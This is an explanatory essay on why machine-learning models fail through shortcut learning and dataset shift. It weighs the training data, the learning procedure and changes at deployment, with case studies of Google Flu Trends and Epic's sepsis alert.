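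The optimiser, the method that turns errors into weight changes, also affects which feature a network relies on. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, added to each image of a handwritten digit a single pixel whose position also identified the digit. They trained one network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and another on the same images with Muon, a newer and faster optimiser, then tested both on images where the pixel pointed to the wrong digit. The SGD network mostly followed the digit, while the Muon network mostly followed the pixel. The experiment reverses Zech's by fixing the data and varying the procedure. When the pixel was made brighter, however, the Muon network became better than the SGD network at reading digits without the pixel. Neither optimiser is therefore at fault in general, and choosing between them requires some knowledge of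 the shortcut.

### Equal scores, different models

Sometimes the same procedure produces different models by chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They looked for these differences with stress tests, which use inputs chosen to expose a particular weakness.

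In one experiment, researchers trained five copies of the language model BERT that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. They then trained each copy further, 20 times with different seeds, to rate how similar two sentences are. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings, so by the usual test the models were nearly interchangeable. For the stress test, the researchers checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these results and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models. The data and code were the same, so the differences in how strongly the models relied on the gender shortcut came from the seed alone. But even the lowest correlation was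 well above zero, which suggests that the data pushed every model in the same direction.

Their image experiment has a similar limit. Fifty networks that differed only in their seed averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The spread grew more than twentyfold, but it was still small compared with the 56-point fall in accuracy, which all fifty networks shared. Underspecification explains why networks trained the same way fail to different degrees, but it doesn't explain the drop they share.

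It is also unclear whether this evidence counts against the learning procedure or the data. D'Amour and colleagues write that the training data often contain too little information to separate a good rule from a shortcut, and someone who blames the data could make the same argument. The learning procedure is more clearly at fault in Puli's task, where the data do contain that information.

Chance also matters in judging the remedies. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations of medical imaging to show that when results vary between seeds, more evidence is needed to claim that one model beats another. Puli and colleagues averaged their benchmark results over only two seeds.

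### Two newer ways to change the learner

Most classifiers learn the probability of a label given the input, p(y | x), and can stop improving once a few cues predict the label well. A generative classifier learns what inputs look like for each label, p(x | y), so it has to model the bird as well as the background. It then uses Bayes' rule to work out which label makes the input most likely. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compared the two kinds on five benchmarks and tuned all the models without using knowledge of the shortcut. On the waterbird photographs, worst-group accuracy was 32.2% for the standard classifier and 79.4% for the generative one. On tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data, accuracy was 78.3% for the standard classifier and 90.8% for the generative one. The standard classifier's 32.2% is far below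 the 69.1% in Puli's experiments, possibly because Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch.

Larger standard networks did no better on the waterbirds, so size doesn't explain the gain. But the method has drawbacks. On the online comments, worst-group accuracy rose from 53.3% to 61.4%, but overall accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. Classifying an image also requires running a large image-generating model many times for each possible label, an amount of computation that Li and colleagues call impractically high.

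A much easier change is to raise the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour matched the digit in 97.5% of training images. On test images where colour was no guide, one standard network scored between 68.3% and 91.5% depending on the learning rate, and higher rates generally did better. The range was wider for a larger network on the same digits (55.7% to 86.4%) and much narrower for a simpler one (72.7% to 76.1%). A network trained on the celebrity photographs had a worst-group accuracy of 40.9% to 48.2%.

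Researchers disagree about why large training steps help. Puli and colleagues suggest that they keep training from maximising the margins. On CelebA, they found that a high learning rate narrowed the gap between the losses on counterexamples and other examples. Barsbey and colleagues found that it widened this gap on two digit datasets. They propose that large steps make the model overconfident while it still follows the shortcut. Its confident mistakes on the counterexamples then dominate the loss, so training shifts the model away from the shortcut. They acknowledge that this explanation is far from complete.

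### When the shortcut carries real information

The case for blaming the learning procedure is most convincing when a stable feature determines the label. Puli and colleagues limit their claim to such tasks, and Barsbey and colleagues make the same assumption. The cue in Puli's task would not count as spurious under the definition in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, because it adds no information beyond what the stable feature provides.

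Medicine often lacks such a feature. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show, so the ink carried information, and the most accurate model for those photographs would use it. The marker in the invented hospital is similar, because the lung sign is imperfect. A procedure that minimises average error on such data should find the shortcut, and a better optimiser would only find it more reliably.

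Which situation applies can depend on how the labels were made. An X-ray contains nearly everything that determined its label if the label records what a radiologist saw in the image, but not if the label came from a laboratory test, as the Spanish COVID-19 labels did. Either situation could therefore apply to a detector for a given disease.

More training data can move a model away from a shortcut or towards one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description's length is the number of bits needed to state a rule plus the bits needed to correct its errors, and only the second part grows with the number of examples. Suppose a shortcut rule takes 100 bits to state and 0.3 bits per label to correct, while a stable rule takes 1,000 bits to state and makes no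 errors. The shortcut gives the shorter description up to 3,000 examples, and the stable rule does beyond that. But if the most accurate rule uses cues to where an image came from, that rule will give the shortest description once the dataset is large enough, even if it is complicated. A small dataset can then protect against the shortcut. Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on coloured, watermarked digits switched between features much as this theory predicts.

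Generative classifiers also lose their advantage when the stable feature is noisy. Li and colleagues compared simple linear versions of both approaches on artificial data with a shortcut that was right 90% of the time. The generative version did better on counterexamples when the stable feature had a standard deviation of 0.15, small enough for that feature alone to be right almost every time. At 0.6, the generative version did worse than the standard one on both ordinary data and counterexamples, although the stable feature alone would still have been right about 95% of the time.

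A critic of the learning procedure can answer that the aim of training is part of the procedure too. The developers did not have to minimise average error on one hospital's images, but a different aim needs information about which cues to trust, and the development data may not supply it. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) changed the learning procedure using knowledge from doctors rather than from the data or the algorithm. They built models to predict ten-year survival from the records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. Some models predicted better survival at a more advanced stage of cancer, with everything else equal. The researchers asked clinicians which features should affect survival in only one direction and added the answers to the training as constraints. The models then behaved plausibly and performed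 as well as before.

Even when a perfect stable feature exists, the learning procedure is only partly to blame. Puli's theorem requires counterexamples to make up less than a tenth of the training data, and his experiment is right at that limit. LaBonte and Muthukumar's result requires the share of counterexamples to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. If the share stays constant, they find preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the real rule, though it also keeps the shortcut. Memorising exceptions is easy only while there are few of them, and their number depends on who collected the data and whether anyone rebalanced it. The invented hospital, with one counterexample in twenty images, would meet Puli's rarity condition, but its data has no perfect feature for a better procedure to find.

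## The case for blaming the change in deployment

The marker-based model in the invented hospital was right on 95% of images, and it would have stayed that accurate if nobody had moved it. People who blame the change in deployment argue that a model is valid for a particular place and period. They consider a cue good if it predicts the diagnosis there, and think it becomes a problem only when the hospital changes its routines or somebody installs the model elsewhere.

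### Valid here, for now

In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, Finlayson et al. (2021) call the mismatch between development and deployment data a major cause of malfunction in clinical AI. Their leading example is a sepsis alert that the University of Michigan Hospital switched off early in the pandemic. They sort the causes of the mismatch into changes in technology (a new scanner or records system), in population and setting (a merger with rural practices), and in behaviour (payment rules that lead doctors to record a diagnosis more often).

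Their checklist includes several failures that other researchers call shortcuts. It lists the hip-fracture model that relied on the scanner under technology, Zech's pneumonia model under disease incidence, and skin-cancer classifiers misled by surgical ink under clinical practice. The checklist is a sensible guide to what a hospital should watch, but a less convincing account of causes. The hip-fracture model did no better than chance on matched patients even though nobody had changed a scanner, so the weakness was there before any change in deployment. The letter also recommends retraining or adjusting the model for almost every item on the checklist, so blaming the change does not rule out new data as the repair.

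In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that a good test result describes a model's performance only at that place and time, because patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time. When researchers tested one model of COVID-19 mortality on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries, its pooled AUROC was 0.77, but its expected AUROC in a new group ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. A model may even do worse at a hospital that records a symptom more carefully than the development hospital did, because developers fitted it to the less careful records.

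Some of the performance a model loses at a new site comes from differences between the patients rather than from anyone's mistake. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 models of cardiovascular disease whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in outside data. Adjusting for differences between the two groups of patients raised the outside figure to 0.68. About a third of the fall therefore came from the new patients being more like one another, which makes them harder to rank by risk.

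The best example for those who blame the change in deployment is EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers checked it against 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start it predicted a death rate of 5.6% when the actual rate was 4.1%. By the end it predicted 7.6%, nearly three times the actual rate of 2.8%, though it still ranked patients by risk about as well as before. Care had improved, and no dataset collected before 2001 could have shown how well surgeons would do in 2011. A model can even make its own predictions wrong, if doctors respond to a high predicted risk by treating the patient and the patient survives.

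In the X-ray marker case, staff at the first hospital knew from the start that they sent patients with suspected pneumonia to one machine, and anyone could have guessed that other hospitals did not. EuroSCORE's developers had no such fact to ask about.

### What the developer claimed

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) take the argument further in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. If performance is a property of a model in a particular hospital, a test at another hospital cannot certify it, especially when researchers choose the test data because they are available. They argue that a model that predicts which patients will be readmitted should not work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, and that if it did, the result would need explaining.

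The readmission model is a well-chosen example because it depends on what Finlayson and colleagues call operational inputs, meaning facts about how a hospital delivers care. Such inputs can be very informative. Their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* cites a study in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, when doctors ordered the test mattered more to a predictive model than the result. A hospital that changed its ordering routine could make such a model less accurate even if its patients stayed the same.

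But few developers sell a model for one hospital. *All models are local* (2023), a longer version of Youssef's argument, notes that companies market their models across the United States and Europe, and that the software firm Epic first released its sepsis model as a one-size-fits-all product. A company that does this claims more than local validity, so if the model fails at a second hospital, its success at the first is a weak defense. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (2023) states the ordinary standard that a model should work for the outcome and population it was developed for, and that developers should test it on a representative sample of that population and address poor results before anyone uses it.

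Whether the cue was a defect therefore depends on the model's intended use, which in dependable computing is part of the specification. A marker-based model built for the first hospital alone would meet its specification, but the same model sold to both hospitals violates it before the second hospital has switched the model on. Moving the model reveals the violation, but the developers caused it by offering the model for a hospital where its main cue is uninformative.

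Nigam Shah, a leading advocate of local models and a co-author of Youssef's paper, accepts something close to this. In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), he calls the demand that every model work everywhere "a bit misplaced", but makes an exception for models based on biology alone, which should work the same way for all people. A pneumonia detector is supposed to be such a model. The marker gives it an operational input that nobody chose to include, so Shah's own distinction counts against the detector.

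This reply refutes the simplest form of the deployment diagnosis, in which a developer offers a model for general use and then blames the buyer's hospital for being different. It is much weaker when conditions change over time. A contract that covers "adult patients at this hospital" may not say for how many years, or through which changes. Hospitals routinely replace scanners, and a developer ought to expect that. It is harder to blame anyone for not anticipating a pandemic. New treatments and billing codes fall between these cases. They are certain to come, but no one knows when, and the term "intended use" does not settle who should have allowed for them.

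A developer can also avoid blame by narrowing the claim about where the model works. If the label limits use to hospitals where staff send suspected pneumonia cases to one machine, the model's reliance on the marker is no longer a defect, even though its weights are the same. That seems right as an account of what the developer owes the buyer, and it lets hospitals with other routines know not to buy the model. But the developer can write such a label only if it has found the marker.

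A change in deployment also cannot explain every failure within the intended use. The model that detects collapsed lungs by relying on chest tubes misses untreated patients, who are the people it is meant to find, even though the hospital has changed nothing. Its reliance on the tubes was a defect from the start, and the remaining question is whether to blame the data or the learning procedure.

### What recurring local validation requires

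To deal with changes that no developer can foresee, Youssef and colleagues propose that each hospital using a model test it repeatedly. They borrow this routine from companies that run machine learning at scale.

1. It gathers past records that contain the model's inputs and the true outcomes, and runs the model on them. A hospital without usable records starts with the next step.
2. It runs the model in silent mode. The model processes current patients, but its output goes into a file for later comparison with what turned out to be wrong with them.
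3. It fine-tunes the model, which means continuing its training on the data from the silent phase. Youssef and colleagues cite a model of patient deterioration that researchers adapted to COVID-19 with data from the first weeks of the pandemic.
4. It puts the model into use and checks whether it helps: what staff do with the output, what it costs, whether it disrupts their work and whether it treats groups of patients fairly.
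5. It repeats the tests at intervals, and adjusts or retrains the model when performance slips.

Collecting true outcomes takes the most work. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a local study before use, and their rule of thumb is at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group. If 5% of a hospital's chest X-rays show pneumonia, finding 100 cases takes about 2,000 X-rays. At the 1.2% rate in Zech's NIH images, it takes more than 8,000. Somebody has to establish each diagnosis independently of the model, and this work has to be done again for every repetition. Fine-tuning also needs the vendor's cooperation if the vendor controls the weights.

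Youssef and colleagues think a hospital can't skip all this by buying a model that passed its tests at a similar hospital. Their reasons are that nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are, and that hospitals with similar patients may still use different equipment and procedures. The two invented hospitals, for example, differ only in procedure.

Some evidence supports using local data. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared locally trained models for intensive care in Dresden with models trained on an external database, MIMIC-IV, in predicting death, length of stay and readmission. The local models generally did better once there was enough local data, while the external ones were useful where there was little or none. But simpler models kept significantly more of their performance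 than complex ones when moved to a different hospital. The change of hospital was the same for all of them, so it cannot fully explain the performance that the complex models lost.

Few institutions have rules for the later steps. *AI without representation is just inequity at scale* (Tinco Aliaga, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of frameworks for buying and monitoring AI tools. It found that 84% covered planning, 24% covered continuous improvement, and none discussed when or how to retire a tool. The paper is about models that poorer countries import from richer ones. Hospitals in the poorer countries may most need a local test but have the least data to run one.

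Local validation would easily catch the model's reliance on the marker at the second hospital. With only 100 images in silent mode, the standard error on an accuracy of 50% is 5 points, and the model is 45 points below its advertised score. At a third hospital with the same routine as the first, the model would pass the same test at 95%, and fine-tuning would not train it to stop using the marker. The shortcut would then remain in a locally validated model until the routine changed.

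This is a reason to keep external validation alongside local validation. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) still stress that it is important for estimating performance across different settings, and Van Calster and colleagues want more of it, in more places. A developer who tests a model at twenty hospitals learns how much its performance varies between them before anybody buys it, which a hospital can't learn by testing only its own copy.

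### When an unstable cue is worth using

A second, statistical argument for blaming deployment is that a cue can be worth using even if it may one day stop working. In the invented example, using the marker instead of the sign raises accuracy by 10 percentage points while the marker's link to the diagnosis holds, and lowers it by 35 points afterwards. The marker-based model therefore makes fewer errors over its whole life if less than 22% of its images (10/45) come after the change. A hospital that would notice the change within weeks might reasonably prefer the marker. But this reasoning works only if the same patients can expect both the gain and the loss. When a company moves the model to another hospital, the first hospital gets all the benefit and the second gets all the extra errors.

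Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, ran the largest test of a related idea. In theory, an outcome should depend on its causes in the same way everywhere, so a model that uses only causes should generalize better to new domains than one that uses every correlation it can find. They used 16 prediction tasks based on tables of personal records about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each table was already divided into domains, such as groups of patients or places, so they could train a model on some domains and test it on another.

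The researchers sorted each task's features by hand, using published research. The diabetes task has 25 features. They judged four kinds of information (education, past smoking, sex and marital status) to be almost certainly causal, and a wider set of 17 features to be at least arguably causal. They judged six others, such as high blood pressure, to be effects of diabetes. They then trained about 42,000 models with many different methods.

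Models with all the features had the highest accuracy in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, in the training domains and in the new one. Their accuracy also fell no more in the new domain than that of models with only causal features, and in seven tasks it fell significantly less. In all five tasks with features that were effects of the outcome, adding those features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain. Algorithms designed to find causal relationships did no better than ordinary methods trained on the arguably causal features.

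The strictly causal models were a weak comparison. For two intensive-care tasks they used five of 7,491 features, and in seven of the 16 tasks they did little more than predict the most common answer every time. Models using the wider, arguably causal set of features are a fairer comparison. In 15 tasks, their drop in accuracy was indistinguishable from that of the all-feature models, so the extra features did not make the models noticeably more fragile.

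The features that Nastl and Hardt classed as non-causal may not have been the kind that could fail in a new domain. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps. Many of these features kept almost the same link to the outcome in the new domain. Some of the supposed causes, such as race and place of birth in a task about income, were among the features whose link changed most. Either the classification was wrong or unmeasured factors affected the results, but in both cases the experiment contained few cues whose link to the outcome broke.

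Machlanski and colleagues then simulated a cue that does break. The outcome is

y = ax + s·br + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is the other cue (they used several) and s is the strength of its link, which is 1 in training. The all-feature model won when s stayed at 1 and lost when it reversed to −1. A little algebra gives the cases in between. If r is independent of x and both r and the noise have mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared error is 1 + (s − 1)²b² for the model that uses the cue and 1 + s²b² for the one that ignores it. The two are equal at s = 0.5. The cue is worth having as long as it keeps more than half its original strength, and a full reversal quadruples the avoidable part of the error, from b² to 4b².

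Nastl and Hardt's result and the X-ray failures are therefore compatible. Most non-causal cues in ordinary records seem to be stable enough to use, just as a symptom reliably indicates an illness it did not cause. A shortcut is by definition a cue that is not stable enough. Nastl and Hardt write that their findings do not contradict the theory, and they suggest that causal methods may still be useful for predicting deaths across a change in a hospital's record software. Salaudeen et al. (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, found that on benchmarks where a cue's link to the label reverses, high accuracy in the original setting is no longer a strong sign of high accuracy in the new one.

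*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in defending shortcut learning, calling it "not inherently problematic". The paper uses the term for learning an association that exists because the cue and the label share a cause. Its example is a genetic disposition that produces the behavioural symptoms behind a diagnosis and also abnormalities in medical images. If genetic sequencing is too expensive, researchers might train a model to predict the diagnosis from the images. The abnormalities do not cause the symptoms, but biology fixes the disposition's links to both, so one might expect the model to work in other populations.

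In one experiment, researchers put a faint watermark on 80% of dog photographs and 20% of cat photographs, then trained networks to tell the animals apart. The networks had an AUROC of 0.92 on similar pictures and 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was equally common on both animals. Networks trained on such balanced pictures scored 0.89 on both sets. Compared with these, the first networks scored less than 0.04 higher when the watermark still helped predict the animal, and nearly 0.10 lower when it didn't.

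The genetic example shows that relying on a cue that shares a cause with the label is not necessarily a defect, since the cue may hold wherever anyone intends to use the model. This does not justify relying on the X-ray marker, whose link to the label depends on one hospital's habits. Clark and colleagues leave users to decide whether a link is stable enough, which users can do only after finding out which cue the model relies on and why it accompanied the label.

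## Google Flu Trends and the Epic sepsis model: two failures with rival diagnoses

Google Flu Trends and Epic's sepsis alert both failed while in use, and experts disagreed about why. Finlayson et al. list both as examples of dataset shift, but that diagnosis fits only some of the errors.

### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began using searches to estimate what share of American doctor visits were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published this figure from doctors' reports, but with a delay of a week or two. Google compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 CDC data points and combined the 45 terms that matched best. According to *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, early reports put the estimates' accuracy at 97% against the CDC's figures.

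Some of the search terms that matched well had nothing to do with flu. Searches about high-school basketball rise and fall with the flu season, and Google's developers removed such terms by hand. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Parable of Google Flu* that this should have warned the developers that they were fitting a huge number of terms to too few cases. They call the underlying assumption, that a large quantity of data can replace careful measurement, "big data hubris".

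The 1,152 points were weekly figures from regions that have winter at the same time, so any search that people make more often in winter, such as one about basketball, would match them. Luck alone doesn't explain the match, because if the points had been independent, the best of 50 million unrelated terms would have reached a correlation of only about 0.16. Lazer and colleagues call the result overfitting, but it is closer to a shortcut, because basketball searches would also have matched the flu figures in the next ordinary winter. Even with the obviously irrelevant terms deleted, the model could rely on less obvious signs of winter.

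In 2009, a new H1N1 virus (swine flu) spread outside the usual flu season, and Google Flu Trends missed the first wave. Lazer and colleagues conclude that the first version was "part flu detector, part winter detector". Finlayson et al. instead list the miss under unexpected events. The two descriptions are compatible because the pandemic exposed a weakness that fitting the model had created.

*Google Flu Trends Spatial Variability Validated Against Emergency Department Influenza-Related Visits* mentions, alongside the unusual timing, a rival explanation that news coverage changed what people searched for. Alarming news would normally increase flu searches and make the estimate too high, but this estimate was too low. The explanation works only if people switched to terms the model did not count, such as the name of the new virus.

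In September 2009 Google released a new version that used data from the start of the pandemic, as Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) describe in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*. It relied more on searches about flu and less on searches about its complications. The new version followed the second wave better. This supports blaming the original data, because the pandemic had supplied examples of flu out of season. But the second wave came later in the year, when a model that only detected winter would also have done better.

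The later errors were in the opposite direction, with estimates too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. They were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season and reached more than double the CDC's figure in the next. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that the estimated peak of the 2012–13 season also came three weeks late. Reliance on winter can't explain overestimates that continued through two summers. Alarmed news coverage of flu during the 2012–13 season may have contributed, but the overestimates had begun more than a year earlier.

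Lazer and colleagues think changes to Google's search service are the more likely cause. In June 2011 Google reported that it had started suggesting related searches, so a person who looked up flu might also search for flu treatments. In February 2012 it reported that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever and cough. Either change could increase flu searches even if no more people were sick. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold rose and fell with the model's errors.

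This evidence is circumstantial. Google never published the 45 terms, and the researchers had to use a public tool that covered only national data, although Google had built the model on regional data. The long run of overestimates also began in August 2011, two months after the first change and six months before the second, so the timing fits the first change better. If the explanation is right, the cause was a correlation shift in a relevant cue. People with flu do look up flu treatments, but Google would have changed how many such searches each case of flu produced.

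A much simpler forecast, based on CDC figures that were three weeks old, predicted current flu levels more accurately than Google Flu Trends did. On data not used for fitting, a forecast from past CDC figures and the time of year had 36% less error than Google's estimates. A forecast that also used Google's estimates and their recent errors had 52% less. The searches contained useful information, since adding them to the CDC figures cut the remaining error by a quarter. Google's error in one week also helped predict its error in the next, so Google could have corrected much of the overestimate by recalibrating the model against each new CDC report.

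The comparison also makes the model's early accuracy less impressive. Flu levels change slowly from week to week, and a 2010 study had already found Google Flu Trends not much more accurate than a simple projection from two-week-old CDC data. Google recalibrated the model again for the 2013–14 season and stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

### The alert that Michigan switched off

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. Epic, whose software stores many American hospitals' patient records, released a model in 2018 that repeatedly calculates a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 for each patient. The model is a logistic regression developed on data from three health organisations. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a score of 6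 or more triggered an alert.

In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. Finlayson et al., one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, say the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Suppose 20 of 100 feverish patients used to have bacterial sepsis, and 100 COVID-19 patients then arrive with fever but no bacterial infection. The same temperature now indicates a 10% risk instead of 20%, and a model fitted to the old patients will overestimate the risk.

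Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts at Michigan's hospital and 23 others. Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after, daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

The share may also have risen because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left patients who were sicker on average. If all the missing patients had been too healthy to cause an alert, the share would have risen to 14% with no change in the number of alerts. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from a change in who was admitted or how ill they were. Some of those alerts may have been justified, since many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill, but the researchers did not measure accuracy.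 *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work which found that the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19. Fever could still explain the extra alerts, because the scores could have been too high for all patients, as EuroSCORE's were. But the finding suggests that the pandemic mainly affected how well the alert threshold worked, rather than how well the model ranked patients.

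### The same hospital before the pandemic

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019, before COVID-19 could have affected the results. Of these hospitalisations, 7% involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's threshold, it flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

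Part of the gap came from a different definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. His team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the CDC. He added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but used a definition that mattered less to patients. Michigan had also supplied none of the development data, so both the hospital and the definition changed, and the study's results do not show how much each change lowered the score.

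Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that each hospital should do. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more cases, and it would not change the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds. The researchers' threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

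Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, according to a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That is 7% of the study's 2,552 sepsis cases, and the researchers cited the same percentage as evidence of how little the model added. According to MedCity News (2021), Epic cited a University of Colorado Health preprint in which the model was more accurate than that system's existing warning score. A model with an AUROC of 0.63 could still be better than what a hospital already uses.

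### Counting only the predictions that could help

Kamran and colleagues removed the ambiguity by keeping the hospital, the patients and the definition of sepsis fixed, and changing only which of the model's risk scores they counted. They used the scores the model had already produced for 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis.

Each calculation used the patient's highest score from a different period. The first period ran until discharge. The second ended when the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The third ended then or at the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, whichever came first. That sign was an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (lactate builds up in the blood in severe illness). In 84.8% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal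 criteria.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, flagged patients were about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient. The model's inputs included antibiotics, and Kamran and colleagues suspect that it relied on clinicians' decisions to treat or test. That would be a shortcut, because the model is meant to warn clinicians early.

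But the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 overstates that reliance. Early in a stay, a model has fewer test results of any kind. A patient's highest score also depends on how long the model monitors them. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while patients without it stayed for a median of 86 hours and so had more time to reach a high score. This may be why the AUROC fell slightly below chance.

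To allow for such effects, the researchers built a comparison model from vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographics and past visits, without information about current orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, compared with 0.09 for this model, so about 0.06 of the fall can be attributed to reliance on orders. This is a rough estimate because the two models differed in other ways. The comparison also suggests that deleting the orders would not have given Michigan a useful early warning, since a model without them was hardly better than chance before clinicians acted.

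The third calculation is formally a distribution shift, because the hours before treatment are a different distribution from the whole stay. But nothing in the hospital had changed, and the model had been making these early predictions since its first day in use. The stricter test only separated them from later predictions that were easier to get right. Testing a model at the point when its predictions are supposed to be useful can therefore reveal a shortcut without any shift in deployment.

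### Two faults that need different fixes

Fever belongs in a sepsis model because bacterial infections cause it. They still did in 2020, but COVID-19 had become another common cause. Data from 2018 could not have taught the model how often a feverish patient would have COVID-19 instead, so this part of the failure supports those who blame the change in conditions during deployment. The hospital needed staff who would notice the extra alerts and had the authority to pause them. It could then raise the alert threshold or refit the model to the new patients.

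The model's use of doctors' orders was a fault from the start, even without any change in the hospital. Neither counting alerts nor calculating the AUROC over whole stays, which gave a reassuring 0.87, would have revealed it. That score can improve when doctors act sooner, because the model then has their orders earlier. Developers have to fix the fault during development by choosing inputs that don't reveal what the doctor already suspects, dating the onset of sepsis independently of treatment, and testing on predictions made before anyone has acted.

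Doctors everywhere order tests and antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so the orders would work as a cue at other hospitals too, as chest tubes do for treated collapsed lungs. The learning procedure is harder to fault here, because Epic had dated the onset of sepsis by when clinicians intervened, and a model that used signs of intervention was doing its assigned task well.

Google Flu Trends had a similar pair of faults. Its reliance on winter came from the original fitting, while its later overestimates probably came from changes to a relevant signal. Regular recalibration suits the overestimates but would have worked poorly for the reliance on winter, because a model that detected winter matched the CDC's figures well enough in ordinary years, and the error showed up only after the first wave had arrived.

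### Epic's second version

Epic says it began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared, and released it in August 2022. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that the company adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and organ damage. According to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic also reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and recommended training it on each hospital's own data. The new model combines many decision trees instead of using logistic regression. Because Epic changed the labels, inputs, learning procedure and local fitting together, it is difficult to say which change helped.

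The second version of Epic's sepsis model is a large improvement overall. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. For predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, the second version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians recognised sepsis, the second version scored 0.80 to 0.90. At Michigan, this restriction lowered its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.80, a much smaller drop than the first version's.

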